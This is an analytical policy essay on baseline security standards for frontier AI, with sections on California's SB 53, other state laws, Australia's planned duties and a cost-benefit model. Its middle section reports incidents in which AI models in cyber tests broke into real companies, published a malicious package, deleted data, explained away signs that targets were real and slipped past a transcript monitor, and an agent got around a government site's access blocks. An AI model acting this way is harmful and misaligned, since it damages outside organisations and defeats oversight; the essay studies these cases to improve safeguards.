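The case for a common minimum standard is stronger for model weights than for most business data, because a thief can target the least secure of several developers with similar models. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers face independent yearly theft risks of 1%, 1% and 10%, so the chance that at least one loses its model is 11.8%. Making the first two perfectly secure lowers that chance only to 10%, while reducing the third's risk to 1% lowers it to about 3%. One careful company therefore cannot solve the problem by improving its own security.

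Baseline safeguards are also practical at the lower security levels. RAND's experts mostly agreed about what ordinary criminals can do, and measures such as multi-factor login and a register of copies of the weights suit any developer. The objection that fixed lists suit some organisations badly is weaker when the list covers perhaps 15 companies doing similar work and lets them use equivalent measures.

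Tailoring security to each company makes more sense when the attackers are the most capable ones. Defending against a state's best hackers can require isolated networks and special hardware, which would slow research and could ruin a small firm. It would be wasteful to spend that much protecting a model little better than a freely available one. The experts also disagree about the strongest attackers, which is another reason not to fix every measure in advance. A developer working with a government agency that has access to intelligence could probably design better protection for a particular data centre.

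Developers know their own systems best, so they should have a lot of freedom in deciding how to stop an attacker. Deciding which attackers to defend against is a separate matter, because developers have a financial reason to assume a weak opponent and usually know less than governments about what foreign states are planning. Mitch and colleagues sketch a regime in which the US government would assign high-risk developers to tiers, set goals for protection against states and carry out its own simulated attacks. They expect it to give the strongest security of their four options, at the highest cost to industry. The European code leaves the choice of attacker to the developer, so a company that does not expect a state to try to steal its weights can write a Security Goal that excludes states. The AI Office would then have to argue that the company should have expected it.

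## The 2026 intrusions during AI cybersecurity tests

AI developers also rely on outside companies to test their models. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during exercises that Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up, built. Irregular's test networks should have had no internet connection, but some did.

In these exercises, known as *capture the flag*, the tester invents a company, hides a piece of information on its network and has the model break in to find it. Anthropic runs them without the filters it puts on its public models, because the filters would block the exercise almost immediately. It told its models that they had no internet access, but did not tell them which systems were off limits.

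### The four incidents at Anthropic

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. On 9 September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also examines why the models behaved as they did.

The fourth intrusion was the earliest, in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for giving up did not work. It tried to end the task seven more times. It also got into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its computing budget.

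Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. After failing to find the hidden information, it came across the company, whose name was nearly the same as the fictional one's. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within an hour, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated.

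The last case involved an unreleased research model whose target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target and tested whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

### The Google and Meta cases

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during an exercise whose fictional company also shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time and "acted appropriately", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026).

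Much less is known about Meta's case. Meta confirmed on 5 August that a model had hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed some of the hacked company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective, but it does not appear to have done so. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the model had evidence that its target was real.

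### Faults that a simple check could have found

Several of the causes had nothing to do with how a particular model behaves. The table pairs each with a simple check that would probably have exposed it:

| Fault | Known cases | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Working internet connection | All | Try to reach an outside address from every machine in the exercise |
| Fictional company with a real company's name | Opus 4.7, Gemini | Look up the name |
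| Target that became unreachable | Opus 4.6, research model | Watch the target and end the run if it fails |
| Broken command for giving up | Opus 4.6 | Try the command |
| No stated limits on where to look | All four Claude models | Read the prompt |
| No alarm that stopped the run | All four Claude models | Trigger it on purpose |

The first check matters most, since Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. The check has to cover every machine, because the research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. A tester who checked only the model's own machine might have found no problem.

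Waiting for a model to misbehave would be a poor way to find an open connection. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500, though many of the others may have had no open connection. A tester could watch hundreds of runs without an intrusion and wrongly conclude that the network was sealed.

Banning internet access outright would also rule out some useful tests. Irregular argued in its post-mortem that models need the internet for a full test of their hacking abilities (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in its own tests, and Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions there too. A workable minimum would therefore isolate tests from the internet by default and require live monitoring for the exceptions.

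Models can escape even when the connection is closed. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face got out of an isolated test system by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. That system would have passed the connection check, so isolation has to be stronger for models that are better at hacking.

### Behaviour that differed between models

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the extent to which a model acts as its developers intend. It changed its view after further experiments. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions during the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run.

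The researchers also replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence, and two models responded differently. At one point in the Mythos 5 run, stronger signs that the target was real led the model to acknowledge that possibility in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there.

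Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, so more evidence of this did not change its behavior, but signs that it lacked permission did. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the target from 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic could not have learned from a general checklist that one model was explaining away evidence while another was assuming it had permission.

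Even stating the limits in the prompt may not be a reliable remedy. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. These reminders came after the model had begun its plan, so a clear limit at the start might work better. But the run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and the model might not follow one early instruction for that long.

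A good outcome can also be misleading. The research model's decision to stop looked encouraging in July, but when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Google considers Gemini's behavior appropriate because the model stopped. Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is better evidence than a single stop, but Google has published no replays showing that it would stop again.

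As with multi-factor login, having monitoring matters less than how well it works. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The same monitor would have caught the research model's incident, but only because that model wrote about the harm in its reasoning. An inspector could confirm that a company has a monitor, but finding out whether it works requires testing it on the model in question.

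Anthropic had missed all this in its analysis before release. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being real with signs of being simulated and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are uncertain because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded they were in a simulation.

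Anthropic had also passed up a chance to make Mythos 5 more cautious. It trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. A company's detailed knowledge of its model is valuable, but the company still has to weigh what it knows about the risks against making a product people like.

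### Late detection and disclosure

Anthropic found three of the four intrusions on 24 July, a day after it began a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion. It could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. The first review missed the fourth intrusion, which took place in January and went unnoticed until August, when staff found it while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

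Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified the relevant developers later that month. Google and Meta may therefore have learned of their own cases only because OpenAI had published an embarrassing one. This is a good reason for prompt reporting, since one company's report can lead others to look for similar cases.

Google disclosed its incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal approached it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. If Google first learned of the incidents from Irregular, the delay was closer to seven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, Google's reason for the delay was that it did not regard the incidents as misalignment.

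A model's unauthorized entry into an outsider's system would be a better trigger for a reporting rule than misalignment, because the company can establish that the entry happened before it understands why. Anthropic took six weeks to change its diagnosis, so a duty limited to misalignment might not have applied in July but would have by September.

### Safety frameworks and corrective steps

The safeguards in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks mostly address the misuse of released models and the theft of weights. A test network that a supplier hosts for a fictional company has no public users and need not hold any weights, so it is easy to overlook. Anthropic acknowledges that such a network "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing in it is real. None of Anthropic's reports on the incidents cites a rule in its framework that the tests broke.

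From April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and had blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Extra effort does not necessarily fix this weakness of tailored analysis, because the company directs the effort at threats it has already thought of.

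Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July. Before restarting them, it added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person, and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices:

- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
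- Have the model look for ways out of the test system first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State what is off limits as an instruction, not as a description of the environment.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes outside its limits.

This is effectively a baseline, though it isn't called one, and it has a separate procedure for tests that need the internet. Most of it addresses the faults in the table, and Anthropic also follows it internally. Anthropic now includes impossible tasks in its own pre-release tests and has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

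The other companies have disclosed less. Sabin reports that Google's security team contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side. Meta has announced an investigation but has not publicly described any specific changes.

### One supplier and four customers

Irregular says that the similar failures at four leading developers were all the same issue, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as "substantially one problem at one supplier". If so, they are closer to one observation than four, and are weaker evidence of a gap across the industry than four independent failures would be.

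Irregular traces the incidents to a single scenario with an unlucky company name, according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. That may be a simplification, because Anthropic describes several scenarios, and only the Opus 4.7 case depended on a shared name. All of the scenarios had an internet connection that nobody had noticed.

The customers shared the gap as well, since none of the four developers caught the open connection before its model used it. These cases are a biased sample, because a customer that had checked properly would have had no incident to report. Still, the four are among the best-funded AI companies in the world, and smaller developers are unlikely to have checked more carefully.

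A written rule requiring isolated tests would probably not have prevented the intrusions. The networks were already supposed to be isolated, and Anthropic believed they were and told its models so. It could have signed an attestation of isolation in good faith and been wrong. The European code might not have helped either, because its measure on sandboxes may not extend to a supplier's test network.

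A required check before each test would have been much more likely to prevent the intrusions, provided that the rule also assigned someone to do it. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Each side could therefore have assumed that the other had closed the connection. In a letter to Meta, Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards and containment requirements. To prevent a repeat, such standards would need to specify who checks the connection and require them to keep the result of each check, so that the developer or an inspector can see whether it was done.

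## California's move from company plans to state standards

California already had a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), when the models broke out of their tests. The law requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework of its own design, but it does not require isolated test networks or any other particular safeguard. In November 2026, a state report recommended that California set minimum standards. This would add baseline safeguards to company-specific risk analysis, but the legislature has not yet voted on the recommendation.

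### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had stepped back from telling companies how to operate and hoped to achieve similar goals through transparency and reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Developers must publish a framework if they train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Performing 10²⁶ operations would take 20,000 chips almost five months if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

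The law lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the decisions to the company:

| Subject | What the law fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | Define thresholds for identifying them | Where the thresholds lie |
| Unreleased model weights | Describe how the company protects them | Which attackers to stop, and how |
| Existing standards | Describe how the company uses them | Which ones to adopt, and how fully |
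| New models | Publish a report before release, with a summary of the risk assessments | How much risk is acceptable |
| Upkeep | Review the framework every year | What to change |

An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that a July 2025 version of the bill prescribed no particular standards for companies' plans. The final law kept this approach. The US rule for patient records is stricter in one respect, because it requires a hospital's security to be "reasonable and appropriate".

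SB 53 makes one large change to the voluntary system that began in Seoul by requiring companies to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company promises to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons and then skips the test, the state attorney general can sue it.

A legal duty to follow its own framework makes vague promises more attractive to a company, since precise ones are easier to break. OpenAI's framework could be read in two ways on when a model needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and a court would have to choose between them before enforcing it. A framework may also omit a risk that later turns out to matter. Anthropic's apparently didn't cover test networks run by a supplier, so a duty to follow it would probably not have prevented the test intrusions.

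Newsom's later order says SB 53 "established baseline requirements" for safe AI. These requirements are minimum duties to disclose and report. A baseline in the stricter sense, like Cyber Essentials, would also name specific safeguards.

### Incident reports and penalties

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that breaks into a company's database but physically harms no one.

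Under the law's text, published by the California Legislature, people also can't use public records requests to obtain incident reports or companies' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and it could keep details of security flaws from attackers. But it also means outsiders can't yet tell how often companies report or how good the reports are. The state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027.

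Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, considered them relatively weak, even compared with those in the EU's AI Act. The European law caps fines at 3% of worldwide revenue, so a developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. Bad publicity could easily cost such a company more than $1 million, so California's fine may not be the main deterrent.

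Brundage also wanted stronger minimum thresholds for risk. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further and argues that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures. ARI also criticises the process for keeping SB 53 current, in which a state agency recommends changes to key definitions each year but the legislature has to pass them. However, agencies can be slow too, as the update of the American health rule shows.

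### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It originally differed markedly from SB 53 in its definitions, obligations and penalties. An amendment signed in March 2026 then brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The main differences now concern reporting and enforcement:

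| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours after the company determines that one has happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Main oversight bodies | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |

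Illinois followed in mid-2026 with Senate Bill 315. Like the other two laws, it requires developers to publish their safety protocols and risk assessments and to report critical incidents to the state. KPMG (2026) notes that it adds some requirements of its own.

All three laws rely mainly on procedures, requiring a company to write a plan, publish it and report when something goes wrong. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares the laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper defends this approach as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This argument is strongest for safeguards that are changing, such as filters for dangerous requests, and weaker for a rule that somebody must check whether a test network is connected to the internet.

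California's next decision matters more because the states' laws are similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. KPMG suggests that converging state laws could become a national standard in practice. If New York and Illinois copied California again, a minimum standard set by California could cover most American developers.

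### The September order and the laws on verifiers

In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he ordered state agencies to reconsider the idea after the 2026 intrusions and after several industry leaders had endorsed a call for slower development.

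Earlier that month, he had signed two laws about the people who check AI companies. Senate Bill 813 creates a system for certifying *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies with the technical skill to review AI models for safety risks. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

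Neither law sets a minimum for how safe a model must be. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a commission set minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed version mainly sets rules for choosing and regulating the verifiers. AB 1405 does contain minimum standards, but they apply to AI auditors, not to the companies they audit.

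Both systems still have to be built. SB 813 gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued on 18 September 2026, moved the deadline for publishing the verifiers' application criteria forward to 1 May 2027, and set 1 December 2027 for the auditor registry. The order also asked the agency for recommendations on at least four possible changes to the law:

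- Verification organisations would work inside all large developers' laboratories and carry out periodic audits.
- They would verify companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
- Every frontier model would have a kill switch that a verifier regularly tests.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, including losses of control like the recent ones.

None of these asked the state to write safety standards for developers. The order instead suggested verifying companies' documents against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate. A verifier would then have influenced the standard as well as judged whether a company met it. If companies also chose their verifiers, the verifier with the most lenient standard might attract the most customers, as seems to have happened with payment card scanners.

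### The November report's baseline standards

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went beyond those four topics. Four outside experts advised on it: the AI governance researchers Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and the former White House digital chief Jason Goldman. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced the report on 18 November, the central proposal is that the state should set the minimum rules for AI companies instead of leaving the companies to set their own.

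At the start of December, the division between law and recommendation was as follows:

| | Already law | Recommended in November |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Each large developer designs its own and must follow its published framework | The state sets baseline standards |
| Outside checks | The state must set up systems for certifying verifiers and registering auditors | Developers must undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment |
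| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 48 hours for critical incidents, and more kinds of incident |
| Emergency shutdown | No specific state power | Developers must show they can shut a model down, and the state can order them to |
| AI that develops AI | No specific limit | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state can cap it |

The governor's announcement gives two main reasons for the change. The first is dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The second is *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement warns that people could lose track of how the technology develops. It also criticizes federal inaction and compares self-regulation to a fox guarding a henhouse. Newsom is widely expected to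 run for president, so he has a political motive to contrast California with the federal government.

The incidents are a good argument for outside checks and common rules on testing, but a weaker one for state standards on every subject. A state standard for filters against biological misuse, for example, would not have closed the open connections in the test networks.

The proposed standards are also not very specific yet. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, describes a recommendation for state standards on safety, security and transparency that refer to national and international ones. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a group that helped sponsor SB 53, says the recommendation would give the state authority "to create mandatory minimum safety standards". It would mainly move the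 power to choose safeguards from companies to the state, and an agency would decide most of what the standards require later.

California's standards could be general or specific. The state could require developers to "secure unreleased weights appropriately", which would change little, or require every developer to keep a register of each copy of its weights and let an inspector check it against the servers. Adopting existing international standards would save time and help companies that operate in several countries. But many of those standards set out how to manage risk without specifying safeguards, so adopting one of them would give California another rule about procedure.

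The phrase "all AI companies" in the announcement probably overstates the rules' scope. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, praises the report for recommending that heavy spending on AI research be enough to make a company a "large frontier developer", whatever its revenue. This recommendation would be unnecessary if the rules covered every AI company. It would close a gap, because a well-funded start-up can train a very capable model long before it earns $500 million a year. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also need attention, since a company with more efficient methods could build an equally dangerous model below it.

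AVERI's and Woodside's comments come from the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise that the governor's office selected. They help show what the report contains, but they are not a representative sample of opinion. Even in this collection, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them.

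Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they keep getting work. The report recommends licensing verifiers and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies could not choose their own.

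The report's recommendation on AI that develops AI is more cautious than its publicity suggests. According to the campaign site AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the state would have standby authority to cap such work once it creates a material risk of catastrophe, but the report advises against imposing a cap immediately. The campaign wants a cap now because waiting for clear danger may leave it too late. This disagreement resembles the one about baselines, since a cap could stop harmless research if imposed early and fail to stop anything if imposed late.

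### Bills drafted but not passed

On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom also planned another executive order for the following week, so that agencies could begin the administrative work before any bill passed.

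An order can prepare agencies to carry out a law, but it can't replace the bills. The new legislature meets on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has called the report "a starting point" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. If Becerra calls a special session, any laws the legislature passes in it could take effect immediately.

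In the week of the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its AI agents. A successful lawsuit could make other developers more careful, but courts usually act only after someone has been harmed. An inspector checking against a minimum standard could find an open connection before a model used it.

### Carnegie's case for "trust but verify"

Eight days before the state published its recommendations, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a defence of the approach behind SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, take the phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts had written at Newsom's request and on which SB 53 drew. Their argument runs roughly like this:

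1. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in practices that do not work.
2. Waiting for good evidence could leave society exposed to serious risks.
3. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law should let them design their own safeguards and make them disclose the evidence for them.
4. Government bodies should be able to verify what the companies claim.
5. The resulting evidence can then guide stricter rules where they are needed.

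A law that requires a specific safeguard can become outdated. Suppose that in 2024 a state had required one particular filter against dangerous requests, and that by 2026 attackers had learned to get past it. Companies would have to keep paying for the filter, and inspectors would keep checking for it, until the state amended the requirement to allow better methods. If companies choose their own safeguards, one may find a better filter and the others can copy it.

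The fourth step is the weak point. SB 53 wrote trust in developers into law before there was a system for certifying verifiers, which won't be ready until 2027 at the earliest. Even then, developers won't have to use it for their frameworks unless the legislature requires it. Federal audits of health care providers show how poor an organisation's own risk analysis can be when nobody checks it.

The evidence may also be less useful than the argument requires. If three developers use different monitors on their models, and one reports two serious incidents while the others report none, that developer may have the worst monitor, but it may also have the most capable models or look harder for incidents. With so few companies, no statistical method could reliably separate these explanations. A common definition of an incident and a common duty to look for incidents would help, and both would be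 small baseline requirements.

A minimum standard need not prevent experiments. If every developer has to isolate its test networks, each can still try its own monitor, and researchers can compare results from before and after the rule. The argument that standards lock in bad practices therefore applies mainly to detailed rules on methods that are still changing, and much less to old, cheap measures such as multi-factor login.

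Singer and colleagues concede that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that risks that were once hypothetical are now serious and documented. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. They also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

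They warn that early choices, such as how detailed a company's framework must be, will shape how California manages risk for years. If so, the warning can also be used against their own position, because leaving safeguards to companies can become just as entrenched as a bad rule. Companies will plan their products and staffing around the freedom they have.

Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. Tino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, moved to the state office that receives the incident reports. Cuéllar has since said that Anthropic is encouraged by parts of the November recommendations. This doesn't suggest a simple split between industry and the state.

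The Carnegie and state reports disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both recommend outside verification, better incident reports and attention to AI that develops AI. They differ mainly on who should decide what is good enough while evidence is still limited. Singer and colleagues would let the company decide for now and have its reasoning checked, while the state's experts would let an agency set a minimum that the company couldn't override with its own reasoning.

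### Australia's six planned duties

Australia has proposed a mixture of the two approaches. On 10 November 2026, its government announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, as described in EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). They differ in what they would fix:

| Planned duty | What it would fix |
|---|---|
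| Have security controls for development and deployment | Safeguards, though the government has not named any |
| Manage serious risks from models | An outcome, loosely stated |
| Permit independent evaluations | A procedure |
| Report incidents quickly | A procedure |
| Publish a safety and security framework | A procedure |
| Comply with standards as they are updated | Whatever the standards contain |

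The last duty matters most for the choice between baseline safeguards and company-specific risk analysis. It would let a regulator add specific safeguards later without returning to parliament, which would address ARI's complaint about SB 53. If the regulator never wrote specific standards, the regime would look much like California's existing law plus compulsory access for evaluators.

The government also plans a specialised regulator that could impose significant penalties and would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government has not announced the size of the penalties, an estimate of compliance costs or a date for the legislation.

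The announcement came with a review of an incident in June. An OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when it got around blocks on a government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. The government said the model obtained no personal details. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include considering both a deadline for reporting AI safety incidents and a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. These two measures are separate from the six duties.

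This case is a useful test of any proposed minimum because the model was doing ordinary research, which a rule about isolated test networks would not have covered. A model needs the internet to look up public information, so the relevant safeguards are limits on what it may do when a website blocks it and monitoring that detects when it ignores those limits. A regulator could require every developer to have both, but how well they work would still depend on the particular model, and someone would have to test that.

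### Safeguards fixed by hazard level

A state that wanted more specific standards could also set safeguards by level of hazard. American biosafety guidance does this for laboratories, with four levels of containment that range from ordinary teaching laboratories for harmless microbes to sealed facilities for viruses such as Ebola. Scientists assess the risk of their work to choose a level, then follow the practices for that level. They can use some judgement in choosing the level, but far less in deciding which practices it requires.

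For AI, the lowest level might require multi-factor login and isolated tests, while a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would need a longer list of safeguards. Companies would avoid spending heavily on safeguards for weak models. They would also have less freedom to choose their own safeguards once they reach a threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now choose different ones for similar dangers.

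Classifying the model would be the hard part. A laboratory usually knows which virus it has, and other laboratories have studied the same one. A new AI model has no such history, and its developer may be unable to rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI was with Astra. Better prompting or extra tools can also reveal abilities after release. Even if the state writes every safeguard on the list, a developer that classifies its own model can still lower its obligations by underestimating what the model can do.

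## When minimum safeguards or company analysis works better for frontier AI

Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $5 million a year. It prevents $20 million a year in expected harm at a high-risk firm and $1 million at a low-risk firm. Each firm bears a fifth of the harm it causes, and outsiders bear the rest.

| | High-risk firm | Low-risk firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 20 | 1 |
| Part that the firm would have borne | 4 | 0.2 |
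| Firm's own gain, after the cost of 5 | −1 | −4.8 |
| Society's gain, after the cost of 5 | 15 | −4 |
| Society's gain if the safeguard is half as effective | 5 | −4.5 |

No firm adopts the safeguard voluntarily, because even a high-risk firm would pay 5 to save itself only 4. A mandate produces a net gain of 15 at each high-risk firm and a net loss of 4 at each low-risk one. If a share *p* of the firms are high-risk, the average gain per firm is 15*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 19*p* − 4, which is positive when *p* is above 4/19, about 21%.

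Firms that adopt a safeguard only because they have to may implement it carelessly. If carelessness halves the safeguard's effect, the average gain falls to 5*p* − 4.5(1 − *p*), or 9.5*p* − 4.5. The rule is then justified only if *p*, the share of high-risk firms, is above 4.5/9.5, or about 47%, which is more than double the share needed when firms implement the safeguard carefully.

A regulator able to tell the firms apart would beat both approaches by requiring the safeguard only where the risk is high. With ten firms, three of them high-risk, the total gains would be:

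| | Fully effective | Half as effective |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm chooses | 0 | 0 |
| All ten must adopt | 17 | −16.5 |
| Only the three high-risk firms must adopt | 45 | 15 |

If the safeguard is fully effective, the regulator could spend up to 28 on classifying the firms and still do at least as well as with a universal rule. Wrongly exempting one high-risk firm would leave a gain of 30, which is still more than the universal rule achieves, but wrongly exempting two would leave 15, which is slightly less.

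The regulator can't rely on firms to report their own risk, because a high-risk firm that answers honestly pays 5 to save 4, a net loss of 1. If every firm calls itself low-risk, the result is the same as having no rule. An expected penalty above 1 would remove the incentive to lie. If a lying firm had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a fine of more than 10 would be enough.

In theory, making firms pay for more of the harm would also work. A high-risk firm that bore more than a quarter of the harm would buy the safeguard without being required to, and a low-risk firm never would, so nobody would need to classify them. But firms would have to estimate the harm correctly. A high-risk firm that thought the safeguard prevented harm of only 10 would have to bear more than half of the harm before it bought the safeguard.

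### Conditions that favour each approach

The break-even share of high-risk firms is (*c* − *l*)/(*h* − *l*), where *c* is the cost and *h* and *l* are the harm prevented at high-risk and low-risk firms. Changing these numbers shows when a minimum does better:

- **Harm falls on outsiders.** If firms bore all the harm, the high-risk ones would adopt the safeguard anyway, and a mandate would only add waste at the others.
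- **The fault is common and known.** More firms then need the safeguard. A low cost has a similar effect: at a cost of 2 the break-even share is about 5%, and at 1 or less a mandate wastes nothing at any firm.
- **Outsiders can check compliance.** Otherwise firms may adopt the safeguard carelessly or only claim to have it.
- **Firms' estimates are poor or self-serving.** High-risk firms will then exempt themselves.

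Other changes favour tailored analysis:

- **Risks differ widely.** If only one firm in ten is high-risk, a universal rule loses money even when every firm follows it carefully.
- **Knowledge changes fast.** A required measure loses its effect as attackers adapt, but firms still have to pay for it.
- **Nobody knows the right measure.** If the required one turns out to be a quarter as effective as expected, it prevents harm of 5 at a high-risk firm and costs 5. It would then not produce a net gain even if every firm were high-risk.

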